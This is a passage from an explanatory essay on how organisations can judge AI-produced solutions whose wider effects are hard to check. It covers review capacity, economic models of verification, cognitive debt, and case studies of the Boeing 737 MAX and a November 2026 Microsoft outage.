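Mathematics is the strongest example of judging a solution without understanding it. A proof written in a proof-checking language such as Lean spells out every step, and a fairly small program checks each one against the rules of logic. The check does not depend on the reason for a step, so the program can certify an enormous machine-written proof before any mathematician has understood it. Engineers can use the same approach to prove stated properties of software. People still have to read the theorem itself to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

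In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their protest came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). A famous problem used to be a good test because nobody could solve it without new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing, simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that if machines produce answers faster than people can absorb them, the answers will stop leading to new ideas.

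Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have always built on theorems they do not fully understand. No individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is thousands of pages long. Nguyen considers machine-checked proofs another tool for mathematicians, and compares them to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without any expertise.

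Neither side disputes that a proof can be correct before anyone understands it. They mostly disagree about what mathematics is for. By the medallists' argument, a hospital that accepts a good timetable without learning why it is good will be no better at spotting a bad one, or at knowing what to ask for when its needs change. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (2026) for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. An organisation could likewise accept many answers it has not studied, as long as it keeps people who can study one when necessary.

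Nguyen's comparison holds only partly outside mathematics. A proved theorem stays true whatever other theorems people prove, so mathematicians can combine two results they do not understand without making either false. Solutions in organisations can fail when combined, as the two booksellers' pricing rules did on Amazon.

### Why wider effects are harder to check

The clerk's check works because "finish by six o'clock" is a complete requirement. The hospital has no complete requirement for effects elsewhere, and people often learn they cared about something only after a change has damaged it.

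Even with a full list of things to protect, the hospital would be asking for evidence that something does not exist. Suppose a scheduling system contains a latent defect, which does harm only when particular conditions occur together. If the defect needs three of 30 possible conditions, such as a bank holiday or a failed lift, there are 4,060 combinations to consider. A critic who finds the harmful one can demonstrate it in a single test, but a supplier who wants to show that none is harmful must test them all or find a general argument that covers them. Even that would not rule out harm involving a condition nobody had listed.

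A board can often check a claim that a proposal is dangerous if the person making it describes the chain of events that would lead to harm. A claim that a proposal is safe is harder to check, so it makes sense to pay people to look for harm and to ask them for a specific example.

The outcome also depends on how other people respond. In Braess's road network, trips took longer because drivers changed their routes, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the link. If surgeons learn that the new software fills every gap, they may start booking longer slots to protect their breaks. A check before release covers only how people behave at that time, so it can miss such changes.

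Approvers can therefore judge any part of a solution that has a complete requirement by checking it against that requirement. To judge the rest, they need some understanding of the system, and how much depends on how the system is put together.

### When partial knowledge is enough

The American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a condition for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through their totals or averages.

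Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The inner walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. Suppose a difference in temperature between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between two rooms of equal size halves every ten hours. Room A has one cubicle at 28 degrees and one at 20, and room B is at 16 degrees throughout. After an hour, the cubicles in room A are within about a tenth of a degree of each other, but room B has warmed by only a quarter of a degree. Someone who cared only about room B during that hour could have ignored room A. After two days, room B has warmed by almost four degrees. Someone predicting that change would have needed to know room A's average temperature, but not which cubicle had been the warm one.

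If a hospital works like this building, its ward managers do not need to understand the scheduling software. They need a few figures on how it affects them, such as how many patients will arrive each day, when they will arrive and how ill they will be. Reviewers can leave the solution's inner workings to its designers and concentrate on what passes between departments. Simon's condition also helps to explain why system-wide effects tend to arrive late. Effects take time to spread between weakly linked parts, so a review that covers only the first month may miss them.

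Near-decomposability describes the system as it stands, and a new solution can change that system. For example, software that lets the theatre timetable automatically trigger discharges on the ward turns a weak link into a strong one. The few figures that used to be enough for judging a solution may then be too few, even though each department looks the same as before.

### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems that are harder to separate into parts. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex enough for failures to combine in ways their operators did not expect.

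His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance blocked the flow. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators could have dealt with any one of these failures, but they had to work out the combination within minutes from misleading instruments.

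In the building, tight coupling is like knocking down most of the wall between the rooms. If the temperature difference between them also halved every ten minutes, room B would warm by almost four degrees in the first hour instead of a quarter of a degree. Its occupants could never safely ignore room A, and they would have little time to react.

An organisation can be loosely coupled one day and tightly coupled the next. Ten spare beds on a recovery ward absorb a busy morning in the theatres, as buffering does in Ashby's law. When the ward is full, each extra operation immediately holds up a patient somewhere else. Solutions that remove slack to improve efficiency therefore make their own wider effects harder to judge, and a leader's experience of quieter times becomes a poor guide.

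Perrow placed industries on a chart of coupling and complexity largely by his own judgement, so his theory is hard to test. Researchers also found aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that ran demanding, tightly coupled operations with few accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and routinely letting junior staff stop the work. The staff had a deep practical knowledge of their systems, so their record gives little reason to think that organisations can safely adopt solutions they haven't studied.

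### A machine-found rule that engineers can read

Google has used a solution that its engineers did not design in a system where small mistakes could spread widely. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write many versions of a program and keeps improving those that score best on an automatic test. It produced a rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule reduces stranded resources. Processors are stranded, for example, when they sit idle because their machine has run out of memory and cannot take another job.

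Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlgeriaTech, reporting on DeepMind's May 2026 impact report, gives the same figure and describes newer uses at other companies, including FM Logistic, where delivery routes improved by 10.4%.

DeepMind gave readability as one reason to value the rule. Because the rule is ordinary code, engineers can more easily interpret it, predict what it will do, fix it and deploy it. A good score shows how the rule performed on the jobs in the test, but an engineer who reads the rule can also consider what it would do with other kinds of job.

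A later example suggests that machine-found solutions can be easier to read than human ones. Slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source project that makes compilers, describe an AlphaEvolve rule for making programs smaller. It has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written rules that serve the same purpose, and reduces program size more. Its comments give reasons for its choices, although a plausible comment doesn't prove that the code works for that reason.

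Both examples suit this approach unusually well. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which users can supply an automatic way to score the answers (AIwire, 2025). Engineers can read 143 lines in an afternoon, but not a change of 50,000 lines. Google also owns the data centres and can measure computing resources across all of them, so a gain in one place that caused a loss in another would show up in the total. A hospital would need figures from the ambulance service to check its scheduling software in the same way.

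## What happens when solutions arrive faster than people can check them?

An engineer can spend an afternoon checking one machine-written rule of 143 lines. If forty such rules arrive every week, somebody has to decide which ones will go unread. Review capacity is the amount of change an organisation's people can examine properly in a given time, and an organisation can buy more AI output without increasing that capacity.

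### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a software team has 40 hours a week for review, and a proper review takes one hour. If the team produces 30 changes a week, it can review them all. If AI raises the number to 90, the team must skip 50 or cut each review to about 27 minutes. In that time, a reviewer will probably still confirm that the change does what it should, but skip the slower work of checking what else it affects.

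The team could also queue changes until it can check them, but the queue would grow by 50 a week. After ten weeks it would hold 500 changes, which would take more than 12 weeks to clear even if no new ones arrived.

The number of possible interactions between changes grows faster than the number of changes. A week with n changes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 30 changes to 90 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 4,005. The table is based on an hour for each change and one minute to think about each pair.

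| Changes a week | Hours for the changes | Pairs | Hours for the pairs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 7 | 37 |
| 90 | 90 | 4,005 | 67 | 157 |
| 360 | 360 | 64,620 | 1,077 | 1,437 |

The team has enough spare hours to consider every pair of changes when there are 30, but when there are 90, the pairs alone would take more time than the team has.

The most important assumption here is that any two changes could interact. If the 90 changes are spread evenly across ten parts of a program that never affect one another, each part gets nine changes, and there are only 360 pairs to consider. That is fewer than 30 changes make in an undivided system, which shows the practical value of what Simon called near-decomposability. But the table counts only pairs from the same week, and a new change can also interact with anything already in the system.

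Assuming that every review takes an hour is also a simplification. If AI only splits the same work into smaller changes, reviewers have no more to read than before. A team that can identify risky changes can spend its review time on those, but identifying them takes some of the understanding that a review is supposed to provide.

The team could also spend more than 40 hours a week on review. If AI wrote most of their code, the ten members could each review for 20 hours a week instead of four. Their 200 hours would cover 90 changes and all the pairs. But they can shift that time from coding to review only once, and 200 hours would not be nearly enough for 360 changes.

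### How fast the volume is rising

Some companies have already gone well beyond a threefold increase. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged (accepted into its shared code) an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows about 17,000 a day in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on the 9th, so 30,000 may describe the busiest days better than a typical one. Even at 17,000 a day, an hour-long review of each change would occupy more than 2,800 people for six hours a day, so most changes cannot be getting an hour of a person's attention.

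Spotify's growth in code changes is closer to the example. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the increase led the company to re-examine its quality and reliability controls across the whole engineering organisation.

Rules that require human oversight tend to assume that there is enough capacity for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, assumes that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume. The paper describes conditions under which review becomes nominal, meaning that people still sign things off but no longer examine them. This happens when reviewers or their organisations are answerable for errors, their capacity grows slowly, anyone can easily submit more material, and the volume stays above capacity.

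The last of those conditions fits a scientific journal or an open-source project better than a company, because a company decides who may submit changes and could limit the number of changes. If its reviewers are overwhelmed, that is partly because its managers prefer the extra output.

### An economic model of the gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why managers might prefer it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.) They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task two costs:

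cost to automate = difficulty of the task / AI capacity

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

AI capacity combines computing power with the recorded knowledge AI can use. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than paying a person to do it. It verifies the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend on verification.

The feedback delay is the time it takes for an outcome to become known, from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues argue that a long delay makes verification expensive even when the checking is quick, because whoever signs off remains responsible until the outcome is known. A hospital that changes its surgery timetable can find out the same evening whether its theatres finished by six, but it may need a whole winter to find out whether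 the change makes ambulances queue. By this reasoning, the wider effects of a solution will usually cost more to verify than its direct ones.

Experienced reviewers need less time, which lowers the cost of verification, but they also earn more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half the time but charges three times as much per hour, verification costs 50% more.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples are hypothetical.

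| | Cheap to automate | Expensive to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Affordable to verify** | Safe industrial zone: fitting operations into theatres | Human artisan zone: repairing a theatre's lights |
| **Too expensive to verify** | Runaway risk zone: rewriting the rules for discharging patients | Pure tacit zone: restoring trust between two departments |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly from the easiest to automate to the hardest. When 40% of tasks are worth automating, the gap is minus 10 percentage points, but half of those automated tasks, or 20% of all tasks, are in the runaway risk zone, where tasks are worth automating but people cannot afford to verify them. If AI capacity doubles, 80% of tasks become worth automating, the gap rises to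 30 points and the runaway risk zone covers 40% of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative in this way, and that the danger comes from the unverified tasks themselves.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs produces fewer experts later. In the simplest version of their model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their experience and, at the same wage, doubles the cost of verifying work. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Every correction the remaining experts make can also become training data for the system that replaces them.

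#### Why skipping the check can pay

A firm that releases unchecked work keeps the savings but may not bear all the damage. Suppose a check costs £300 and reliably finds any fault, and one unchecked change in 100 causes £100,000 of damage. The expected damage is £1,000 per change, so the check is worth making. But if only a fifth of the damage falls on the firm, its own expected loss is £200. It then saves an average of £100 on each change it doesn't check, and leaves other people with an expected loss of £800.

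Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks like finished work and the harm emerges later. They write its size as

unverified harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

where alignment, from 0 to 1, is how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. Take an alignment of 0.9 and 1,000 tasks, of which people verify 600. The result is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If the AI work doubles and people still verify 600 tasks, the result is 0.1 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 140. Twice the output brings three and a half times the harm, although the AI has become no worse.

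Firms also spend too little on checking because the tools and lessons it produces help their competitors. If buyers cannot tell how carefully work has been checked, a supplier that checks less can undercut its more careful competitors.

### Is checking really limited by human time?

The model depends on the claim that computing power can multiply output but not verification. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once a machine can perform it, as with running a test, and reserve "verification" for whatever still needs a person. Better automated tests could therefore never disprove the claim. It would be more useful to know how much checking remains for people to do, but the model cannot be used to estimate this because its curves come from illustrative values instead of measurements.

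Catalini and colleagues consider handing the checking to another AI, which would become cheaper as computing power grows. They expect this to produce false confidence, because two systems with similar training tend to miss the same things. A checker that misses one error in ten, independently of the system that produced the work, removes 90% of the errors, while one that shares all of that system's blind spots removes none. Their model includes a large penalty for shared blind spots, but they don't estimate its size. Tests that run a program and software that checks a proof don't have this weakness in the same form.

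Human time may therefore limit the checking of direct effects less than the model suggests. The limit looks firmer for system-wide effects because they can take time to appear. If harm in a hospital takes a winter to build up, even a thousand reviewers working without rest would have to wait that long to observe it. The feedback delay in the formula applies to machines as much as to people, and an organisation can avoid it only by predicting the harm.

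### Why reviewers may not use the time they have

Reviewers who have enough time might still not check carefully. In an essay for a University of Hong Kong research centre, Matthias Fahn and Jin Li argue that organisations reward visible work, such as finished documents and completed analyses, while careful checking is slow and nearly invisible. A polished document is no longer evidence of effort, so someone has to check the substance, but pay and promotion still depend on output.

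Fahn and Li's example is a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. It contained apparent AI errors, including references to papers that do not exist and a misattributed legal quotation. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee. Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the references, which suggests that lack of expertise was not the problem.

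Fahn and Li add that an automated check can make matters worse, because people check less carefully when they believe a system has already checked the work. They recommend that firms use specifications and tests to settle what counts as correct before the work starts, and treat catching a subtle error as grounds for promotion. If firms do neither, Fahn and Li expect them to retreat to standardised, easily checked work, which would leave people with narrower and duller jobs.

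*The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026), which Fahn wrote with Jie Gong, applies the argument to reviewers. A reviewer rewarded for speed will tend to approve everything, and one who faces no consequences for missed errors will check less carefully. Fahn and Gong want firms to hold reviewers accountable when errors surface later as rework, complaints or failed audits.

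Both essays are arguments and present no data of their own on reviewers, but the incentive they describe is easy to recognise. It is harder to hold reviewers accountable for system-wide effects than for false references. If a change approved in March contributes to a failure in another department in November, few organisations will trace it back to the reviewer. A reviewer who has 27 minutes per change could also reasonably object to being blamed for missing a problem they would have found with an hour.

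### What the software data show

If changes arrive faster than people can review them, the changes must either wait or go through with less checking. If they wait, the organisation delivers no faster, even though people write code faster. If they go through with less checking, it delivers faster but more goes wrong. Researchers have found signs of both outcomes.

The best-known data come from annual surveys of software professionals by DORA, a Google research programme. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. In *DORA 2025*, a review of the programme's year, Harvey says that AI improves throughput (roughly, how much software a team delivers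 and how quickly) but often reduces stability, meaning that more releases fail or need urgent repair.

Surveys like this show a correlation between AI use and instability, but they don't establish that one causes the other. Teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI eagerly and cut corners. Harvey told TechTarget that throughput unsurprisingly improved before instability fell, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If Harvey is right, the instability may be temporary.

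*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA has dropped this year's survey and annual report in favour of faster and more qualitative research, so there will be no 2026 edition to check the 2025 results against. The 2025 results are also dated. The journalist Jennifer Riggins says in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) that 61% of the developers in that report had never interacted with an AI agent.

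In 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) says the report describes a dip in productivity for one to three months, followed by a rise. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the same report, gives more alarming figures, with incidents per pull request (a proposed change waiting for approval) up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. Both increases can be true of the same teams over the same period only if the number of pull requests more than halved, but that number usually rises when teams adopt AI. The two figures probably come from different samples or definitions, and neither is a safe estimate.

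The blog post's more modest figure is a rise in the share of changes that fail, from 5% to 6%. At those rates, a team that went from releasing 100 changes a month to 200 would go from five failures a month to 12.

#### Figures from companies that sell tools

Several software companies have published records of what their customers' engineering teams did. These records cover far more work than a survey could and do not rely on memory. However, each company sells products to the teams it describes, and its customers may not be typical.

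Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that the use of AI assistants coincided with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, while delivery across the organisation stayed flat. In the same research, review time rose by 91% and the size of pull requests by 154%. If the increases in number and size apply to the same teams, reviewers had about twice as many pull requests, each about two and a half times as large, which makes about five times as much code to read. The hour allowed for review in the example above may therefore be too short.

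Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies, also finds that faster coding is not leading to faster delivery. CircleCI, which sells a service for automatically building and testing software, examined more than 28 million customer runs. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but the top 5% of teams accounted for most of the gain. AI-generated code also broke more often and took longer to fix.

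A survey by Atlassian, another vendor, suggests that the early savings have shrunk. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. People are bad at estimating time they did not spend, and expectations may have risen, so the fall is better evidence of how developers feel about AI than of how many hours it saves them.

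If an organisation adopts AI but delivers no more than before, whoever paid for the AI will be disappointed, but it is also a sign that some checks still work. A backlog of work awaiting review does less harm than reviewers clearing the backlog by approving work they haven't read.

### Cognitive debt

Changes that pass without proper review also add to a team's cognitive debt, the gap in its understanding of its own system. Storey contrasts this with the more familiar technical debt, which consists of hasty or awkward choices in the code itself. A team can have either kind of debt without the other. For example, AI might write tidy, readable code that nobody on the team has read.

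The example behind the idea comes from an entrepreneurship course that Storey taught, in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through the problem with them, no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

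This is one anecdote about beginners, and Storey does not say that the team used AI, so it cannot show that AI was responsible. It does show how cognitive debt leads to system-wide effects. The students could still write each change but could no longer predict what else it would do, much like the group in Naur's account that took over a compiler without its authors' theory.

Cognitive debt can reinforce itself. People who no longer know the system take longer to review changes to it. If a proper review now takes 90 minutes, the team's 40 hours cover 26 changes instead of 40. The team then skips more reviews and understands even less. Storey warns that cognitive debt rarely shows up as a failed test. The signs are that people hesitate to change anything and rely more and more on one or two colleagues who still know how things work.

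Some commenters told Storey that this is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made it easy to add structure faster than people can absorb it, so even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back. Storey suggests, among other things, that at least one person should fully understand every AI-generated change before it ships. The team with 90 changes a week does not have the 90 hours this would take.

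There is experimental evidence that relying on AI can reduce understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers, most of them junior, complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

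Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, so the trial is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys. But it was small, and it measured what people remembered minutes after encountering an unfamiliar tool. It did not test whether experienced engineers lose their understanding of a system they have run for years, or whether anyone in either group could foresee wider effects.

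### Reasons to think people can keep up

Better models will leave fewer faults for reviewers to find, but if a team triples its changes, each change must contain a third as many faults to keep the total steady. Three years of progress in AI coding make that quite plausible. Tripling the changes also creates about nine times as many pairs of changes that could interact, so the risk from each pair would have to fall to about a ninth to keep the number of harmful interactions steady. A model can lower that risk only if it knows about the other changes.

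Automated testing can grow with the volume of changes more readily than human review can. According to Willison, Anthropic's systems fetch copies of its code about 25 million times a day for automated building and testing. Automated tests also catch some system-wide effects, but only where someone has written down the requirement. Spotify's response went beyond testing to include, according to InfoQ, better monitoring of live systems and more capacity to roll back to an earlier version. Because some faults will still get through, these measures are meant to reduce the damage they cause.

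The uneven results also suggest that the mismatch is not inevitable. If DORA is right that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, a well-run team might gain speed without losing control, and CircleCI's top 5% may include such teams. Nobody has shown that their practices would work elsewhere.

People can also use AI in ways that preserve their understanding. Storey's readers described writing tests that record what a change is for, updating design documents as they go, throwing prototypes away, and having AI explain the code and track dependencies. DORA found that students at Berkeley set themselves limits, using AI to support deep understanding and not to replace it. These practices all take effort, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that extra aids for overseeing agents involve trade-offs between how well people understand a system and how much work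 they have to do.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers in the AI group who handed the task over to the assistant, or relied on it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code it had written, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI. The developers chose their own approaches, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity, and only a few developers took each approach. On average, those who asked only about concepts were also faster than the rest of the AI group, except those who handed over the whole task.

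## What went wrong when organisations approved changes whose wider effects they missed?

Surveys and short experiments show little about how a change can pass its checks and then do harm elsewhere. After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the whole sequence, including who knew what beforehand. They have done this most thoroughly for the Boeing 737 MAX. Much less is public about the US outages of November 2026 and Amazon's outages earlier that year, and AI's role in both is disputed.

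### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

MCAS solved a narrow problem. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was high, the engine casings produced extra lift. This made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. US rules do not allow this, because pilots should have to pull harder as a stall gets closer. MCAS corrected the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

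#### Four times the authority

Boeing first designed MCAS to correct a problem in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to correct that too.

| | Original design | Extended design |
|---|---|---|
| When MCAS acts | Sharp turns at high speed | Also at low speed |
| What triggers it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack alone |
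| Largest movement of the stabiliser each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air. Slow flight does not produce high g-forces, so Boeing had to stop using them to trigger MCAS. At low speed, air also pushes less on the stabiliser, so MCAS had to move it further. Both decisions made sense for the problem Boeing was solving, but MCAS now depended entirely on the angle of attack, which it read from only one of the aircraft's two sensors on any flight.

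MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. The original version would have stopped after about two seconds even if the pilots did nothing. The extended version could run for nine seconds, and if the pilots reversed the movement with their electric trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and react within about four seconds, which guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed. The stabiliser moves 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reaches the full 2.5 degrees in ten. Reaction time had hardly mattered in the original design, but the extended MCAS was safe only if pilots reacted quickly.

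#### The tests that MCAS passed

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It based this rating on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and the rating made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that the tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Unlike the test pilots, who had one problem to deal with, the crews that crashed had several at once and had to work out which mattered.

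Pilots of earlier 737s were used to being able to stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the column. The extended MCAS also had to override that safeguard, because Boeing designed it to work while the pilot was pulling back.

Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House transportation committee, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

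#### What the regulator knew

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees, so the FAA's knowledge of MCAS depended heavily on what Boeing's staff passed on and to whom.

The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* that FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension of MCAS to low speed, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not know. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that information about it was scattered across documents that went to separate groups. The panel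 recommended that regulators assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

Airlines wanted to avoid training pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed believed that MCAS still worked only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person prosecutors charged.

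Between them, people at Boeing and the FAA knew most of the relevant facts about the 737 MAX, but nobody who could have stopped the change knew them all. The case is therefore weak evidence that wider effects are impossible to foresee.

Pilots' actions also mattered, though investigators disagree about how much. Indonesia's investigators listed the crew's handling of the emergency among nine contributing factors, along with a badly calibrated replacement sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board complained in 2022 that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to their crew's performance. The crews' part in the accidents does not justify Boeing's assumption, which had to hold for almost every crew that might face the fault, including tired and inexperienced ones.

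After the first crash, the FAA had a better estimate of the danger. In December 2018 its analysts calculated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software, and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but they were flying too fast to turn it back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

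### The US outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, an overload in the air traffic system grounded flights across the United States, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost use of a classified network. Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, called the events distinct, with different causes. Microsoft has explained its failure in much more detail than the banks or the NSA.

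#### Microsoft's latent defect

The outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of online office software, began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) ranks it among the biggest in the suite's history.

The outage came from an update Microsoft made in July to the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, a defect in the update left tasks inside Windows waiting for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The defect did more harm on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had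 concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) named three conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting software) had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination is normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

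Automatic rerouting then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to a healthy one, which hit the same defect. Suppose 100 servers share the traffic equally. If 14 go out of service, each of the other 86 has to carry 16% more. If 80 are out, each of the other 20 has to carry five times its original load. This reinforcing feedback loop left more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers unresponsive in under two hours.

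Rerouting traffic is a good solution when one server fails on its own, and it probably prevents many small outages. It does harm when every server has the same weakness and extra traffic triggers it. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were also little help, because the change was several months old. According to Constantin, engineers had to write a new update to restore Windows' earlier behaviour.

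Nobody at Microsoft seems to have known about the defect beforehand, so better communication alone would not have prevented the outage. Testers would not have needed to guess the right combination of three conditions to find the defect, because all three increased the load on each server. A sufficiently heavy test on a machine with many cores would probably have exposed it, even if the testers had never thought of Teams or the maintenance schedule. When there are too many possible combinations to test, it can help to look for a quantity that many of them affect.

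Even with its own engineers and records, Microsoft changed part of its explanation. In its preliminary report, it attributed the loss of nearly 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but in its final report it attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Microsoft has ruled out AI as a cause. Its account is detailed, but the company is describing its own failure to customers who may want compensation.

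#### Patches at the banks and the NSA

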